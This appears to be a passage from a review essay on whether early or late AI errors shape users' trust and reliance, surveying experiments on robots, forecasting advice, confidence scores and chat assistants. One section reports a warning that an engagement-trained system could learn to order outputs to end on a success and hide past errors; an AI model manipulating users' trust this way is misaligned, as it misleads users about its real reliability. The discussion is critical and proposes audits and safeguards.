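In a student experiment reported in a 2025 conference abstract from the Berlin University Alliance, participants rated an AI system as more trustworthy when its error came early than when it came late, but followed its advice to a similar degree. The abstract suggests that many of them may not have noticed the errors. These experiments therefore provide some evidence that late errors count more in trust ratings, but none that they count more in reliance. Kahr and colleagues found that reliance fell significantly only after early errors.

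### Robots that fail and then succeed

Robot experiments have produced conflicting results on whether early or late failures reduce trust more. Freel and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Luebbers and colleagues in which a robot's failure at the end of a task reduced trust more than one at the beginning or middle. They also cite a 2017 experiment by Rossi and colleagues, set in an emergency, in which severe errors damaged trust more at the beginning than at the end. The second result is hard to reconcile with the belief-adjustment model if people revise their trust after each event, because the model then predicts the strongest recency effect for severe errors.

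Munjal Desai and colleagues (2013) recorded people's trust while they were operating a robot. Early drops in the robot's reliability caused losses of trust that did not show up in a questionnaire after the run. This may explain part of the disagreement, since people in the same experiment can react sharply to early failures during the session and still give more weight to recent errors in their ratings at the end.

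Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, studied recovery after failures by having 326 people bet on a robot arm that had to put a plastic bottle in the trash. Before each of three videos, participants staked $2 of their $10 payment on either the robot or a coin toss, and rated their confidence in the bet. Together, the bet and the rating gave a score from -5 (very confident in the coin) to 5 (very confident in the robot). The first video showed a failure, a failure followed by a success, or a success. The other two always showed successes, and afterwards participants made a final forecast with no money at stake.

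How far scores fell depended on the kind of failure. The average score fell by 3.40 points when the robot pushed the bottle instead of gripping it and by 2.46 when it froze. The score hardly changed when the robot threw away a reusable thermos instead of the bottle, a mistake that 42% of viewers counted as a success. When the robot failed and then succeeded within the same video, scores changed about as much as if it had simply succeeded.

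After two more successes, 95% of all participants favoured the robot with a confidence of at least 3 out of 5. But people whose first video ended in failure averaged 3.88, compared with 4.58 for the rest.

The recovery was fast, but a user who weighs all cases equally would show both the recovery and the remaining gap. If she starts from 0.5 with S = 2, one failure lowers her belief to 0.33, and two successes then raise it to 0.60. That is above where she began but below the 0.80 she would reach after three successes and no failure. Violette and colleagues warn that the recovery doesn't make trust robust to further failures.

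### Rebuilding the use of advice

The flood-forecasting experiment by Leffrang and colleagues followed recovery over more rounds and measured reliance directly, as the share of the distance that people moved towards the advice. Between the second round and the tenth, this share rose by 28 percentage points more for the algorithm than for the human expert, or by 32 points more after adjusting for participants' initial expectations. The estimates come from only 76 people, and the 28-point difference is significant only at the 10% level.

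In earlier advice experiments that Leffrang and colleagues cite, people typically moved 30 to 35% of the way towards the advice, so the 40% average for the algorithm was not unusually low. The display probably helped people get over the bad first forecast. It showed the adviser's average error over the last 34 periods, so participants could see that the first forecast was unusual. A user without such a record would have to work this out from memory.

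Trust can take longer to return. In a study by PNNL (2025), a US national laboratory, people rated a language model's answers to trivia questions. Their trust in the model dropped immediately after an error and recovered far more slowly than their ratings of how reliable the answers were. The study found no difference in effectiveness between three strategies for limiting the damage. The slower recovery may be reasonable, because a rating of one answer can recover as soon as the next answer looks right, while trust in the model has to take the earlier error into account.

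Pareek and colleagues (2024) note that better accuracy often fails to restore trust to its earlier level, and can help only if users notice it. *Adaptation to recent outcomes attenuates the lasting effect of initial experience* found that recent outcomes weakened the effect of people's first experiences on the risks they took in a game about how far to inflate a balloon. Early and recent experience may therefore both matter.

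The speed of recovery from an error could show whether recent cases count for more. With a constant learning rate of 0.1, about seven successes undo half the damage from an error, however long the person has used the system. Under equal weighting with S = 2, undoing half the damage takes 12 successes after an error on the tenth case and 102 after an error on the hundredth, although the later error does less damage initially. An experiment could place the same error at both points and compare how long people take to recover.

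### Ending on a success

If the latest outputs count most, a designer could raise users' trust by reordering outputs, without making the system more accurate. Freel and colleagues warn that designers could arrange for interactions to end on a "high note", and that a system trained to maximise engagement could learn to do this without anyone intending it. They want auditors to look for design patterns such as moving accurate outputs to the end, closing with a confident summary, and hiding past errors. They also propose safeguards, including showing outputs in chronological order by default, writing summaries that reflect the whole interaction, and keeping logs that nobody can alter.

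Freel and colleagues did not test such manipulation, but their results suggest its effect would be modest. Trust was only 0.26 points higher when a severe error came first rather than last, and no higher when the error was mild. The student experiment also suggests that higher trust might not increase reliance.

A designer who wants to put the errors early also has to know which outputs are wrong. A company preparing a demonstration can check them beforehand. In ordinary use, the system's confidence scores are a rough guide to which outputs are wrong, so a review queue that starts with the least certain cases will tend to end on successes. The designer may have chosen that order only because reviewers are most alert at the start.

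## The view that users are mostly learning sensibly

Much of what looks like a stubborn first impression could come from a user who is learning well. On this view, people react strongly to early errors because they have little other evidence yet, and the order in which they see successes and errors has little effect on what they finally believe.

Suppose a user starts out believing that the AI is right 80% of the time, and holds this belief as firmly as if it rested on ten cases (S = 10). She updates by the Beta-Bernoulli rule, which weighs all cases equally. If the first answer is wrong, her belief falls from 0.80 to 8/11 (0.727), a drop of 0.073. If the AI gets the first 19 cases right and the twentieth wrong, the last error lowers her belief from 27/29 (0.931) to 27/30 (0.900), a drop of 0.031. The late error is more surprising, but it changes her belief less because by then the belief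 rests on nearly three times as much evidence.

After 20 cases, she has seen 19 correct answers and one wrong one, and her belief is 0.90 whether the error came early or late. If the next 20 answers are all correct, it rises to 47/50, or 0.94. So a larger drop after an early error is not a sign of bias, but a difference that remained at the end would be.

An early error can also make a sensible user stop relying on the AI for a while, even when a late error would not. Suppose she expects to get 75% of the cases right by herself. The early error lowers her estimate of the AI's accuracy below 75%, so she answers alone until the AI gets two more cases right. The late error leaves her estimate at 90%, so she keeps relying on the AI. Something like this may explain why Kahr and colleagues found a significant fall in reliance only after early errors. It does not explain why Kim, Yang and Zhang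 found that reliance recovered after late errors, because a user who weights all the AI's answers equally would be slow to raise her estimate again after a late error.

### When the system may have changed

Weighting all past cases equally stops being sensible when developers update a system or users bring it new kinds of work. Suppose an AI gets 95 of its first 100 cases right, and then a bad update cuts its accuracy to 60%. After 20 more cases, 12 of them right, a user who weights every case equally would still estimate its accuracy at 89%. A user with a constant learning rate of 0.1 would be down to about 64%. However, her estimate would keep fluctuating even if the system were stable. If the AI's accuracy stayed at 80%, her estimate would typically be off by about nine percentage points.

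People seem to learn as if systems change. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) compared several learning rules on data from three earlier experiments, in which 240 students classified ships on a maritime display with the help of an automated adviser. After each ship, they learned whether the adviser had been right and estimated the chance that it would be right next time. In seven of the eight conditions, the adviser's accuracy shifted without warning, in some cases between 95% and 55%.

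Under the rule that fitted best overall, a person keeps two running estimates, one that changes slowly and one that changes fast. They normally report the slow estimate but switch to the fast one when the two differ widely. In every condition, equal weighting was the best-fitting rule for at most 9% of the people whose answers clearly favoured one rule.

Strickland and colleagues point out that favouring recent cases helps people adapt quickly, for instance after a cyberattack on the system. Equal weighting did no better (4%) in the condition where accuracy stayed at 75% throughout. Favouring recent cases may still have been reasonable there, since nobody had told these students that the accuracy was fixed. People also raised their estimates when the adviser had just been right, which is harder to defend. The experimenters had set the number of right answers in each small batch, so a right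 answer was less likely after another right answer than after a wrong one.

### Runs of errors

If a system's accuracy can change, two errors in a row are stronger evidence of a fault than two errors far apart. Suppose a user thinks the system either works normally, with 5% errors, or has a fault, with 50% errors, and that it has a 2% chance of switching between these states on each case. After a long series of right answers, one error raises her estimate of the probability of a fault from about 4% to 30%. A second error on the next case raises it to 82%. If five right answers come between the two errors, her estimate after the second error is only 37%.

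She has good reason to be warier after the run, but only briefly, because eight right answers in a row bring the probability of a fault back to about 6%. People who stay suspicious for much longer are either assuming that faults are rarer and more persistent than in this example or giving the earlier run too much weight.

The two-speed rule treats runs in a similar way. With the average settings Strickland and colleagues estimated for one condition, a belief of 0.90 falls to 0.87 after one error and to 0.38 after a second error immediately after it. If five right answers separate the two errors, the belief falls only to 0.86 after the second.

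This creates a problem for experiments that put all the errors in one block. If people who meet four errors in a row at the start trust the AI less than people who meet four scattered errors, the cause could be that the errors came early or that they came together. Comparing an early block with a late one, as Nourani, King and Ragan did with their insect labels, keeps the clustering equal. But if a user thinks the system can change, an early block of errors suggests that it has since been repaired, and a late block suggests that it has just broken, so she should trust it less after the late block. A recency effect in such an experiment could therefore be sensible, while a primacy effect would be harder to justify.

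An experiment on language models, not people, comes closer to separating the effect of when failures happen from the effect of how close together they are. In Chen's *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026), teams of four AI agents played a series of escape games in which an agent could pay a coin to check a teammate's part of the password. Chen scripted one teammate to fail in particular games. In the games where that teammate was right, agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of their checks at its part when its failures were in games 1 and 2, but only 24% when they were in games 1 and 5, about the same as after a single failure. For Claude Opus 4.6, the shares were 53% and 37%. The total number of checks hardly differed, so the timing of the failures affected which teammate the agents checked rather than how much they checked.

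Chen argues that an agent simply counting evidence would not behave like this, because there were just as many spread-out failures and one of them was more recent. That is true of an agent that assumes its teammate's reliability is fixed, but an agent that allows for change has a reason to take adjacent failures more seriously. Chen suggests that the agents carry a compressed story from game to game, and that two adjacent failures fit more easily into the story that this teammate is unreliable.

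The comparison probably exaggerates the effect. For the schedule with failures in games 1 and 5, the average includes three games played before the second failure, when the agents had less reason for suspicion. Each schedule also had only ten runs per model. The effect of the failures' timing varied by model. In the last three games, Opus singled out the culprit more after an early pair of failures than after a pair in games 4 and 5 (55% against 39%), while GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did the reverse.

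### How far people revise their beliefs

Biswas and colleagues collected belief reports that show how closely users follow the equal-weighting rule from case to case. Their simulated assistant was right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning travel and 90% when answering questions about images. The order of the tasks varied, and errors occurred at random points within each task, so the experiment was not designed to test the order of errors.

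For every case, Biswas and colleagues compared the change in a person's reported belief with the change that the Beta-Bernoulli rule requires. A slope of 1 would mean that people changed their beliefs by the full amount. The main estimate was 0.52, so on average they changed their beliefs in the right direction but only by about half as much as the rule requires.

Learning too slowly does not by itself make first impressions last. An average slope of one half is consistent with two kinds of user. One counts every case as half a case, so all cases still have equal weight and she needs more of them to change her belief as much. The other compares each outcome with her current belief and closes half as much of the gap as the rule prescribes. Early cases count for more with this second user, because 1/r, where r is her learning rate, grows by 2 with every case rather than 1. With S = 10, the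 first of 20 cases would have about 1.7 times the weight of the last. The effect is small: a single error would lower her final belief by about one percentage point more if it came first than if it came last.

The average also combines two very different kinds of response. In the reanalysis by Biswas and colleagues, two thirds of the reports did not change after feedback. The slope was 0.494 across all the reports they could compare with the rule, but 0.949 among those that changed. Users therefore appeared to learn at half speed partly because the average mixed reports that stayed the same with reports that moved about as far as the rule requires.

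Rounding can hide learning or exaggerate it, so rounded reports don't justify concluding that people learn nothing or that they learn almost perfectly. Suppose a user has a belief of 0.80 and S = 10, and rounds her reports to the nearest ten. Four right answers raise her belief to 0.82, 0.83, just under 0.85 and then 0.86. She reports 80 three times and then 90, although her belief rose every time. The jump to 90 is about nine times as large as the change in her belief on that case, because it includes earlier changes she had not reported. Looking only at reports that moved can therefore make people seem more responsive than they are, and Biswas and colleagues warn against reading the 0.949 as evidence of near-perfect learning.

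The effort needed to report an estimate also affects how often people revise it. Forsgren, Juslin and van den Berg (2024), in *Further perceptions of probability*, asked 60 people to estimate the share of blue rings in a box over 2,000 draws, while the share slowly changed. Participants who had to grab and drag a slider left their estimate unchanged for about 25 draws at a time, compared with about 6 for those whose slider followed the mouse. The easier slider did not make estimates significantly more accurate. Forsgren and colleagues infer that people hold an inner estimate and decide separately when to update the one they report. They also found that telling people the box might change made them revise more often and more accurately, as one would expect of sensible learners.

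Still, some of the unchanged reports probably do reflect unchanged beliefs. In the reanalysis, some people never moved the slider in all 30 cases, even though the outcomes they saw conflicted with their reports as much as other people's did. By the end of a task, their reports were off by an average of 29.5 percentage points, compared with 21.1 for everyone else. Their choices might show whether they had learned anything, since handing fewer cases to the AI after its errors would mean that their beliefs had changed without their moving the slider.

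Biswas and colleagues also found that whether the AI was right or wrong on the first case in a task did not significantly predict whether a person's reports then stayed flat (p = 0.21). They fitted 18 models to 656 sequences of ten reports. The "first impression" model, which has a one-time shift after the first case, did best in 31 of the sequences, and a model based on recency did best in 25. These counts are rough because ten reports are too few to tell many of the models apart. Reports changed slightly more often in the first three cases (about 37% of the time) than later (about 29 to 33%), as expected if people become surer with experience.

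These results do not support the idea that the first case has special influence, but they do not rule out a primacy effect, because they mostly concern whether reports changed rather than where beliefs ended up. One could test for primacy with the same data by comparing the final beliefs of people whose errors happened to come early with those of people whose errors came late. The comparison would be fair because everyone saw the same number of errors in a given task and the errors were placed at random. It is not among the original paper's five hypotheses.

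### Unlearning a wrong assumption

Li and Steyvers (2026) provide better evidence in *Learning to Trust* that people can overcome a mistaken starting point. They showed 200 people 50 answers from a simulated AI and asked whether each was right. Participants could rely only on the AI's confidence score for each answer, and they found out after each judgment whether the answer was right. When the AI was overconfident, they judged 55% of the first ten answers correctly and 87% of the last ten.

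Users also seem to have given the most weight to the most informative outcomes. In Li and Steyvers's fitted model, an overconfident AI's errors changed people's general trust faster than its successes did, with learning rates of 0.46 and 0.29. With an underconfident AI, successes had the higher rate, 0.51 against 0.14. If people simply reacted more strongly to errors than to successes, errors would have had the higher rate in both cases.

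Li and Steyvers reversed the confidence scores for some participants, so that a high score meant the answer was probably wrong. In this group, 44% were still right on no more than 60% of the last 20 cases. Participants had assumed before the experiment that high confidence means high accuracy, so this is not a primacy effect, but it shows that feedback on every case does not always correct a wrong belief.

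### The reply from those who think first impressions last

People who think first impressions last can accept the arithmetic but still question the experimental conditions. Biswas's participants saw the AI's answer and the correct one even when they chose to work alone, so they saw its later successes whether or not they used it. Outside the laboratory, a wary user might avoid the AI and miss those successes.

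Defenders of this view can also point out that beliefs carried over between tasks. Biswas and colleagues found that people who ended one task with a belief 10 points higher started the next about 3 points higher, although the assistant's accuracy in one task did not predict its accuracy in the next. The researchers treat this as a failure to learn rationally, which seems too strict because the same assistant did all three tasks and people could reasonably expect some connection. The carryover is also modest. A 10-point gap after the first task would shrink to about one point by the start of the last, even if none of the carried-over gap wore off during the middle task.

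*The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (Holland and Neyedli, 2025) provides the most direct evidence for the reply. Its 80 participants judged whether images were mostly orange or mostly blue, with advice from an automated assistant and feedback on every trial. Over six blocks of 50 trials, the assistant's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Someone who weighed all trials equally would end up estimating the assistant's accuracy at about 75% in either order, so the groups' trust should have converged. Instead, the group that began with the accurate assistant reported higher trust throughout, and the gap did not change significantly from block to block. That group's performance also followed the assistant's accuracy more closely, which suggests that they relied on it more.

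This result is less secure than it looks. Holland and Neyedli report the difference in trust as F(1, 452) = 28.1, but 452 degrees of freedom is far too many for a comparison between two groups totalling 80 people. The test probably counted each person's ratings in different blocks as separate observations, which would make a chance difference between the groups look more certain than it is. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) reports an earlier experiment with rising and falling accuracy, which found no difference in trust between the groups (F(1, 78) = 0.05). Neither experiment found that trust followed the assistant's accuracy from block to block, which is also a problem for the view that users learn sensibly.

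## Early confidently wrong answers and trust in confidence scores

When an AI system shows confidence scores, an early failure could lower a user's opinion of the whole system, or it could change what she takes a high score to mean, so that "90%" no longer persuades her. A confidently wrong answer, which is a wrong answer shown with a high score, would be the obvious cause of the second effect.

The confidence bars in the cooking-video tool did not clearly help students, but that experiment did not measure how students interpreted the bars. The betting game that Dhuliawala and colleagues ran in 2023 comes much closer to measuring this.

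### The betting game

Participants each saw 60 questions, one at a time, each with an answer from a simulated question-answering system and a confidence score. They judged whether the answer was right and bet between 0 and 10 cents on their judgement. They then learned whether the answer was right, and won the amount they had bet if they had judged correctly or lost it if they had not.

When the researchers tried real trivia, people looked up the answers, so the game used questions with fictional premises and no findable answers. The confidence score was therefore the only guide to whether an answer was right. The game took less than seven minutes on average.

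A control group of 39 people saw only ordinary cases, in which the AI was right 70% of the time. Right answers had confidence scores between 45% and 85%, and wrong answers had scores between 20% and 55%. Another group of 30 people saw ten ordinary cases, then five confidently wrong answers with scores between 70% and 100%, then 45 more ordinary cases. For a third group of 40, those five wrong answers were replaced with five right answers with scores between 10% and 40%.

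Dhuliawala and colleagues call the ordinary cases calibrated, but they are only loosely so. Under their rules, every ordinary answer scored above 55% was right, and every one scored below 45% was wrong. Between those scores, about two in three were right. A user who accepted every answer scored above 45% would judge about 91% of ordinary cases correctly, and could do better only by luck.

People who saw the confidently wrong answers bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in the control group, and judged 78% of cases correctly, compared with 89%. The 78% probably includes the five bad cases, which almost everyone would have misjudged at first. An analysis comparing each person's bets before and after the bad cases found a drop of 1.4 cents.

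Right answers with low scores also lowered bets, but much less than confidently wrong answers did. The two groups differed less in earnings. After the fifteenth case, the control group gained 5.2 cents per case, people who had seen right answers with low scores gained 4.2, and people who had seen confidently wrong answers gained 4.0.

Part of the remaining difference may come from how often each kind of score appeared. About 26% of ordinary cases had scores of 70% or more, and 17% had scores of 40% or less. A user who has learned to doubt high scores therefore has more chances to act on that doubt than one who has learned to doubt low scores. Outside the game, the two kinds of mistake are rarely equally serious. Dhuliawala and colleagues give the example of cancer detection, where having a doctor check a scan by hand does less harm than a misdiagnosis.

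### From one bad case to nine

Dhuliawala and colleagues then varied the number of confidently wrong answers. These always began after the tenth case, and the table shows results from the nineteenth case on. The change in bets comes from the before-and-after analysis, and amounts are in cents.

| Confidently wrong answers | Change in bets | Gain per case | Average bet, to case 40 | Average bet, after case 40 | Correct judgements, to case 40 | Correct judgements, after case 40 |
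|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 5.3 | 6.6 | 6.8 | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | -0.5 | 4.8 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 87% | 88% |
| 3 | -0.8 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | -1.4 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 5.3 | 86% | 90% |
| 7 | -1.2 | 3.7 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 80% | 86% |
| 9 | -0.9 | 2.9 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 72% | 84% |

The change after a single bad case was not statistically significant. The groups had 27 to 39 people each, so small differences between rows mean little. For instance, people who saw three bad cases gained slightly more than people who saw one.

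The row for five bad cases shows that users' judgements can recover while their bets stay low. After case 40, these users judged the AI's answers almost as accurately as the control group (90% against 92%), but they still bet less (5.3 cents against 6.8). Their smaller bets accounted for most of the gap in gains at that stage. If bet size was unrelated to whether a judgement was correct, matching the control group's accuracy would have closed only about a seventh of that gap.

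A user's decision to accept an answer depends only on whether she thinks it is more likely right than wrong. If she used to think answers scored 80% had a 0.94 chance of being right and now thinks 0.72, she still accepts them all, but she has reason to bet less on each. An experiment that recorded only whether people accepted the AI's answers would have found an almost complete recovery. In practice, the remaining doubt might make users check answers more often, or hesitate to use the system when a mistake would be serious.

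### How much caution the bad cases justify

The bad cases always came at the same point in the game, so the results show that their effect on trust lasted, but not that early errors matter more than later ones. Some lasting effect is sensible, since five confidently wrong answers are evidence about the system.

Suppose a user weighs all cases equally and keeps a separate belief about answers scored 70% or more. She starts from a belief of 0.5 with S = 2, which statisticians call a Beta(1,1) distribution. An ordinary case produces a score this high with probability 0.7 × (0.15/0.40), or 0.2625, and the answer is then always right. Over 60 ordinary cases she can expect 15.75 such answers, so her final belief is

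(1 + 15.75)/(2 + 15.75) = 0.94

If five of the 60 cases are confidently wrong, she can expect 14.44 right answers with high scores, alongside the five wrong ones. Her final belief is

(1 + 14.44)/(2 + 14.44 + 5) = 0.72

Even an unbiased user would still be noticeably warier of high scores after 45 good cases. Her belief would fall from 0.78 before the bad cases to 0.38 just after them, then climb back above 0.5 at about case 24.

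The same calculation helps explain why people who saw nine bad cases judged so poorly. Nine confidently wrong answers would lower her belief to 0.27, and it would not return to 0.5 until about case 43. Until then she would bet against every high score and judge only about 65% of ordinary cases correctly. The actual group judged 72% correctly up to case 40 and 84% afterwards. They could have made this long run of mistakes without being biased against the AI, because someone who drew too strong a lesson from the bad cases would make the same mistakes.

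Bets are harder to predict. A correct bet won as much as an incorrect one lost, so a person who cared only about her expected winnings would bet the full 10 cents whenever she thought her judgement was more likely right than wrong. People in the control group bet less than 7 cents on average, so they evidently bet less when they were less sure. A simple rule for such a person is to bet 10 × (2p - 1) cents, where p is the probability she assigns to her judgement being correct. She then bets nothing at p = 0.5 and 10 cents when she is certain.

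The table applies this rule to two users who weigh all cases equally. The first treats all scores of 70% or more alike, while the second separates scores of 70% to 85% from higher ones. This separation is useful because ordinary answers never scored above 85%, but about half of the confidently wrong ones did. The second user's final belief about scores of 70% to 85% is 0.82, compared with 0.94 if she had seen no bad cases. Each figure in the table is the drop in the average bet, in cents, caused by five bad cases.

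| | Cases 19 to 40 | Cases 41 to 60 |
|---|---|---|
| User who treats scores of 70% or more alike | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| User who separates scores above 85% | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Actual difference from the control group | 1.2 | 1.5 |

The actual drop is about the size one would expect from sensible users, but it did not fade as expected. If users weighted every case equally, their doubts would shrink as good cases accumulated, yet the actual gap did not shrink in any of the five groups that saw bad cases. This is the best sign in the study that the bad cases had a more lasting effect than the evidence justified, though it relies on small groups and a guess about how people turn beliefs into bets.

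The lasting effect may have been more cautious betting rather than a new interpretation of the scores. Five losses in a row could make someone bet less on everything. Dhuliawala and colleagues found that bets changed across confidence levels, which fits this explanation better than a loss of faith in high scores alone. They also trained statistical models to predict each bet. A model using only the current score was off by 2.9 cents on average, and one that also used the user's history was off by 2.0 cents. In models that included history, the user's average past bet mattered about twice as much as the score. Some of this reflects the difference between bold and timid people, but it also suggests that people settle on a usual bet and stay near it. Biswas and colleagues' participants likewise left their reported beliefs unchanged after most cases.

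Dhuliawala and colleagues have published the bets, so anyone could test this explanation. If the confidently wrong answers changed what a high score meant to users, bets on scores of 70% or more should have fallen furthest behind the control group's. Bets on scores around 30% should have changed little, because those errors gave users no reason to doubt that answers with low scores tend to be wrong.

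### Doubt about other kinds of question

Confidently wrong answers to one kind of question also made people more cautious about another. In a further experiment, Dhuliawala and colleagues mixed trivia with mathematics and made the AI confidently wrong about only one of them, trivia for 31 people and mathematics for another 31. Afterwards, bets fell by 0.94 cents on the affected kind of question and by 0.53 cents on the other.

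More than half of the drop therefore carried over. A user might reasonably assume that a system calculates its scores the same way for every subject, which would make misleading scores in mathematics some evidence that its trivia scores are misleading too. But the result could also occur if people simply bet less after losing money. Dhuliawala and colleagues point out that a single product may use different models for different tasks. If so, a user could lose confidence in a part of the product that had never misled her.

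### Moving the bad cases

An experiment to test for primacy would give all participants the same 60 cases, with the five confidently wrong answers grouped at the start, middle or end. Participants would then all bet on the same further set of cases without seeing the outcomes, so that they couldn't learn from the test. They would also estimate how many answers out of 100 would be right at a given confidence score, because bets reflect caution about money as well as beliefs about accuracy.

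The table shows what three kinds of user would end up believing about answers scored 70% or more. It uses the same learning rates as the earlier example of 20 cases, but counts only those answers, rounded to 14 right and 5 wrong.

| Learning rate | Bad cases first | Bad cases in the middle | Bad cases last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls fast | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Constant | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Equal weighting | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

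If people bet by the rule above, either of the first two learning rates would produce a difference of about 1.7 cents between the group that sees the bad cases first and the group that sees them last. This is slightly more than the late gap in the original study, which compared groups of 30 and 39 people. If order effects are this strong, the experiment would need fairly few people, but weaker effects would require more. Participants would also need to know that the system stays the same throughout, so that they don't mistake a late block of bad cases for a new fault.

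No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this, either with numerical scores or with the confidence that language models express in words, but newer studies show how people learn from scores over repeated use.

### Learning a new meaning for a score

Li and Steyvers provide the strongest evidence against the idea that a score's meaning becomes fixed early. As in the betting game, their participants had only the score to go on. Li and Steyvers modelled how each participant translated scores into expected accuracy:

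log(v/(1 - v)) = b + w × log(c/(1 - c))

Here c is the AI's score, and v is how likely the participant thinks the AI is to be right, given that score. b measures her general trust, and w measures how strongly she responds to differences between scores. At a score of 50%, the last term is zero, so v depends only on b.

At the start, an average participant treated a confidence score of 50% as a 65% chance that the AI was right. The fitted values of b imply that, after 50 cases with feedback, people with an overconfident AI treated the same score as about a 13% chance, and people with an underconfident AI treated it as about a 92% chance. The correct figures were close to 0% and 100%, so both groups had corrected most of their initial error.

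Among the people who saw reversed scores, those who never learned the reversal ended with a w of about zero, which means they were largely ignoring the scores by then instead of interpreting them as they had at first. Those who did learn it ended with a w of about -2.

This experiment has two limits as evidence about early failures. Each AI was miscalibrated in the same way throughout, so the experiment couldn't show whether people recover from a bad start when the AI improves. Participants also only judged answers right or wrong, which may miss lasting effects, since in the betting game such judgements recovered while bets stayed low.

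People may also learn less when they have to think about more than the score. In an experiment with 126 people, *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* found that most did not recognise miscalibration. They relied too much on an overconfident AI and too little on an underconfident one.

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, also found that people tended to trust the confidence an AI stated. Their 184 participants solved 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI that labelled its confidence high, medium or low. The advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when the label suited the answer (high for right answers, low for wrong ones), but by only 2 points when the label was misleading. People accepted wrong advice more often when it came with high confidence, and mostly rejected correct advice that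 came with low confidence.

All participants saw the puzzles in the same order. Fregosi and colleagues chose it at random, except that they kept wrong answers and misleading labels out of the first three puzzles to avoid making people too distrustful. They were guarding against lasting damage from a bad start, but because everyone had the same good start, the results can't show whether such damage occurs. The results may also overstate how readily people accept confident advice from a system that has misled them from the beginning.

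A user's general trust in the system also affects her decisions, even when she sees a confidence score. In *Adjust for Trust*, people saw a confidence score with every answer and received feedback after each of 30 decisions. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its right diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. If early errors lower general trust, people could use later answers less even when they still read the scores correctly.

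The study used ten random sequences of cases for each combination of task and AI, so some participants saw more early errors than others. But the sequences also contained different cases, so comparing them would mix the effect of order with the effect of content.

### When the AI is gone

Seeing an AI's confidence scores can also change how sure people are of their own judgements. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can indicate cancer. They trained on 100 images with feedback, practised with predictions from an AI that was 94% accurate, and then worked without feedback or AI. During practice, some saw the AI's original scores, which were too cautious for its accuracy. Others saw corrected scores, which were mostly close to 0% or 100%, and a third group saw only the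 AI's classifications.

Only the cautious scores improved people's calibration once the AI was gone. Before people saw these scores, nearly half of their estimates were either 10% or below or 90% or above. Afterwards, fewer than 40% were that extreme, and the average calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041. These people improved no more than the other groups at telling the cells apart, so they seem mainly to have learned to express less certainty.

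The effect of the scores therefore continued after people stopped using the AI, but all participants saw the scores at the same stage, so the experiment cannot show whether scores seen early have more influence. The result complicates the advice to show calibrated scores, because people did not learn best from the scores that described the AI most accurately. Earlier work by Vodrahalli and colleagues had also concluded that deliberately uncalibrated scores can improve people's decisions with an AI. Dhuliawala and colleagues reply that this work did not follow the effects over time. An exaggerated score may help with one decision and still reduce trust in the system when the answer turns out to be wrong.

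### Confidence in conversation

Most people now see AI confidence in a chat assistant's wording rather than as a percentage. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) varied a chat assistant's early accuracy. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The fifth conversation tested how much participants still followed it.

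When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the model 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the model's record made no reliable difference. Participants followed it 38% of the time if it had always been right and 48% of the time if it had always been wrong.

With feedback, four conversations were enough to change reliance in the fifth. The change came mostly from falling trust in bad assistants, since reliance was high from the start and good assistants gained little. Li and Steyvers's participants also began by treating a confidence score of 50% as better than even odds. If users begin with high trust, they have more to learn from early failures than from early successes, even when they learn sensibly.

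Jones and colleagues varied how often the assistant had been right, but not when, and they did not measure how confident it sounded. An experiment could test the effect of order by giving all participants two good and two bad conversations and reversing the order for some of them, with the assistant sounding equally sure in all four.

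## Whether users can tell that the AI was wrong

An early failure can make someone rely less on an AI system only if they notice it. If they mistake the wrong answer for a right one, they count it as a success and may even rely on the system more.

In the example of 20 cases, the user whose learning rate falls fast ended with a belief of 0.68 when the four errors came first and 0.93 when they came last, but only because she noticed all four. If she notices each error with probability d and takes the ones she misses for right answers, the expected gap between the two orders is 0.25 × d. With d = 0.38, the gap is about 0.095. An experiment could then find no order effect even though its participants give early cases heavy weight.

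In *Is That Clear?* (2026), an experiment with errors planted in a language model's responses, participants named the error in 38% of the faulty responses, or in 30% if the model had asked them clarifying questions first, a difference that could be due to chance. They reported noticing the specific problem in 50% of the faulty responses without clarifying questions and 40% with them. These shares rise to 73% and 63% if responses that only made participants suspicious are included. Many errors therefore seem to leave a vague doubt, which may affect later reliance less than an error the user can point to.

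Users can also learn of an error long after it occurs. Suppose a lawyer asks an AI system for precedents in her first week of using it and discovers in the tenth that one of them does not exist. The error can affect her reliance on the system only once she discovers it. If first impressions last, it would reduce her reliance less than if she had discovered it immediately, because the system's work had seemed good for ten weeks.

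### Entomologists and novices

Nourani and colleagues' 2020 insect-label experiment compared people who could probably spot the errors with people who probably could not. Of the 111 participants, 55 had studied entomology and 56 were novices, mostly computing students. Each photograph came with a label and a map highlighting the features an entomologist would use to identify the animal. Some animals were easy to recognise and others were hard, such as a metalmark butterfly labelled "brown argus butterfly". Participants never learned which labels were right.

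Trained participants who started with the 21 wrong labels reported lower trust, averaged over the session, than any of the other three groups. The order made no significant difference to novices' trust, and they overestimated the classifier's accuracy in both orders.

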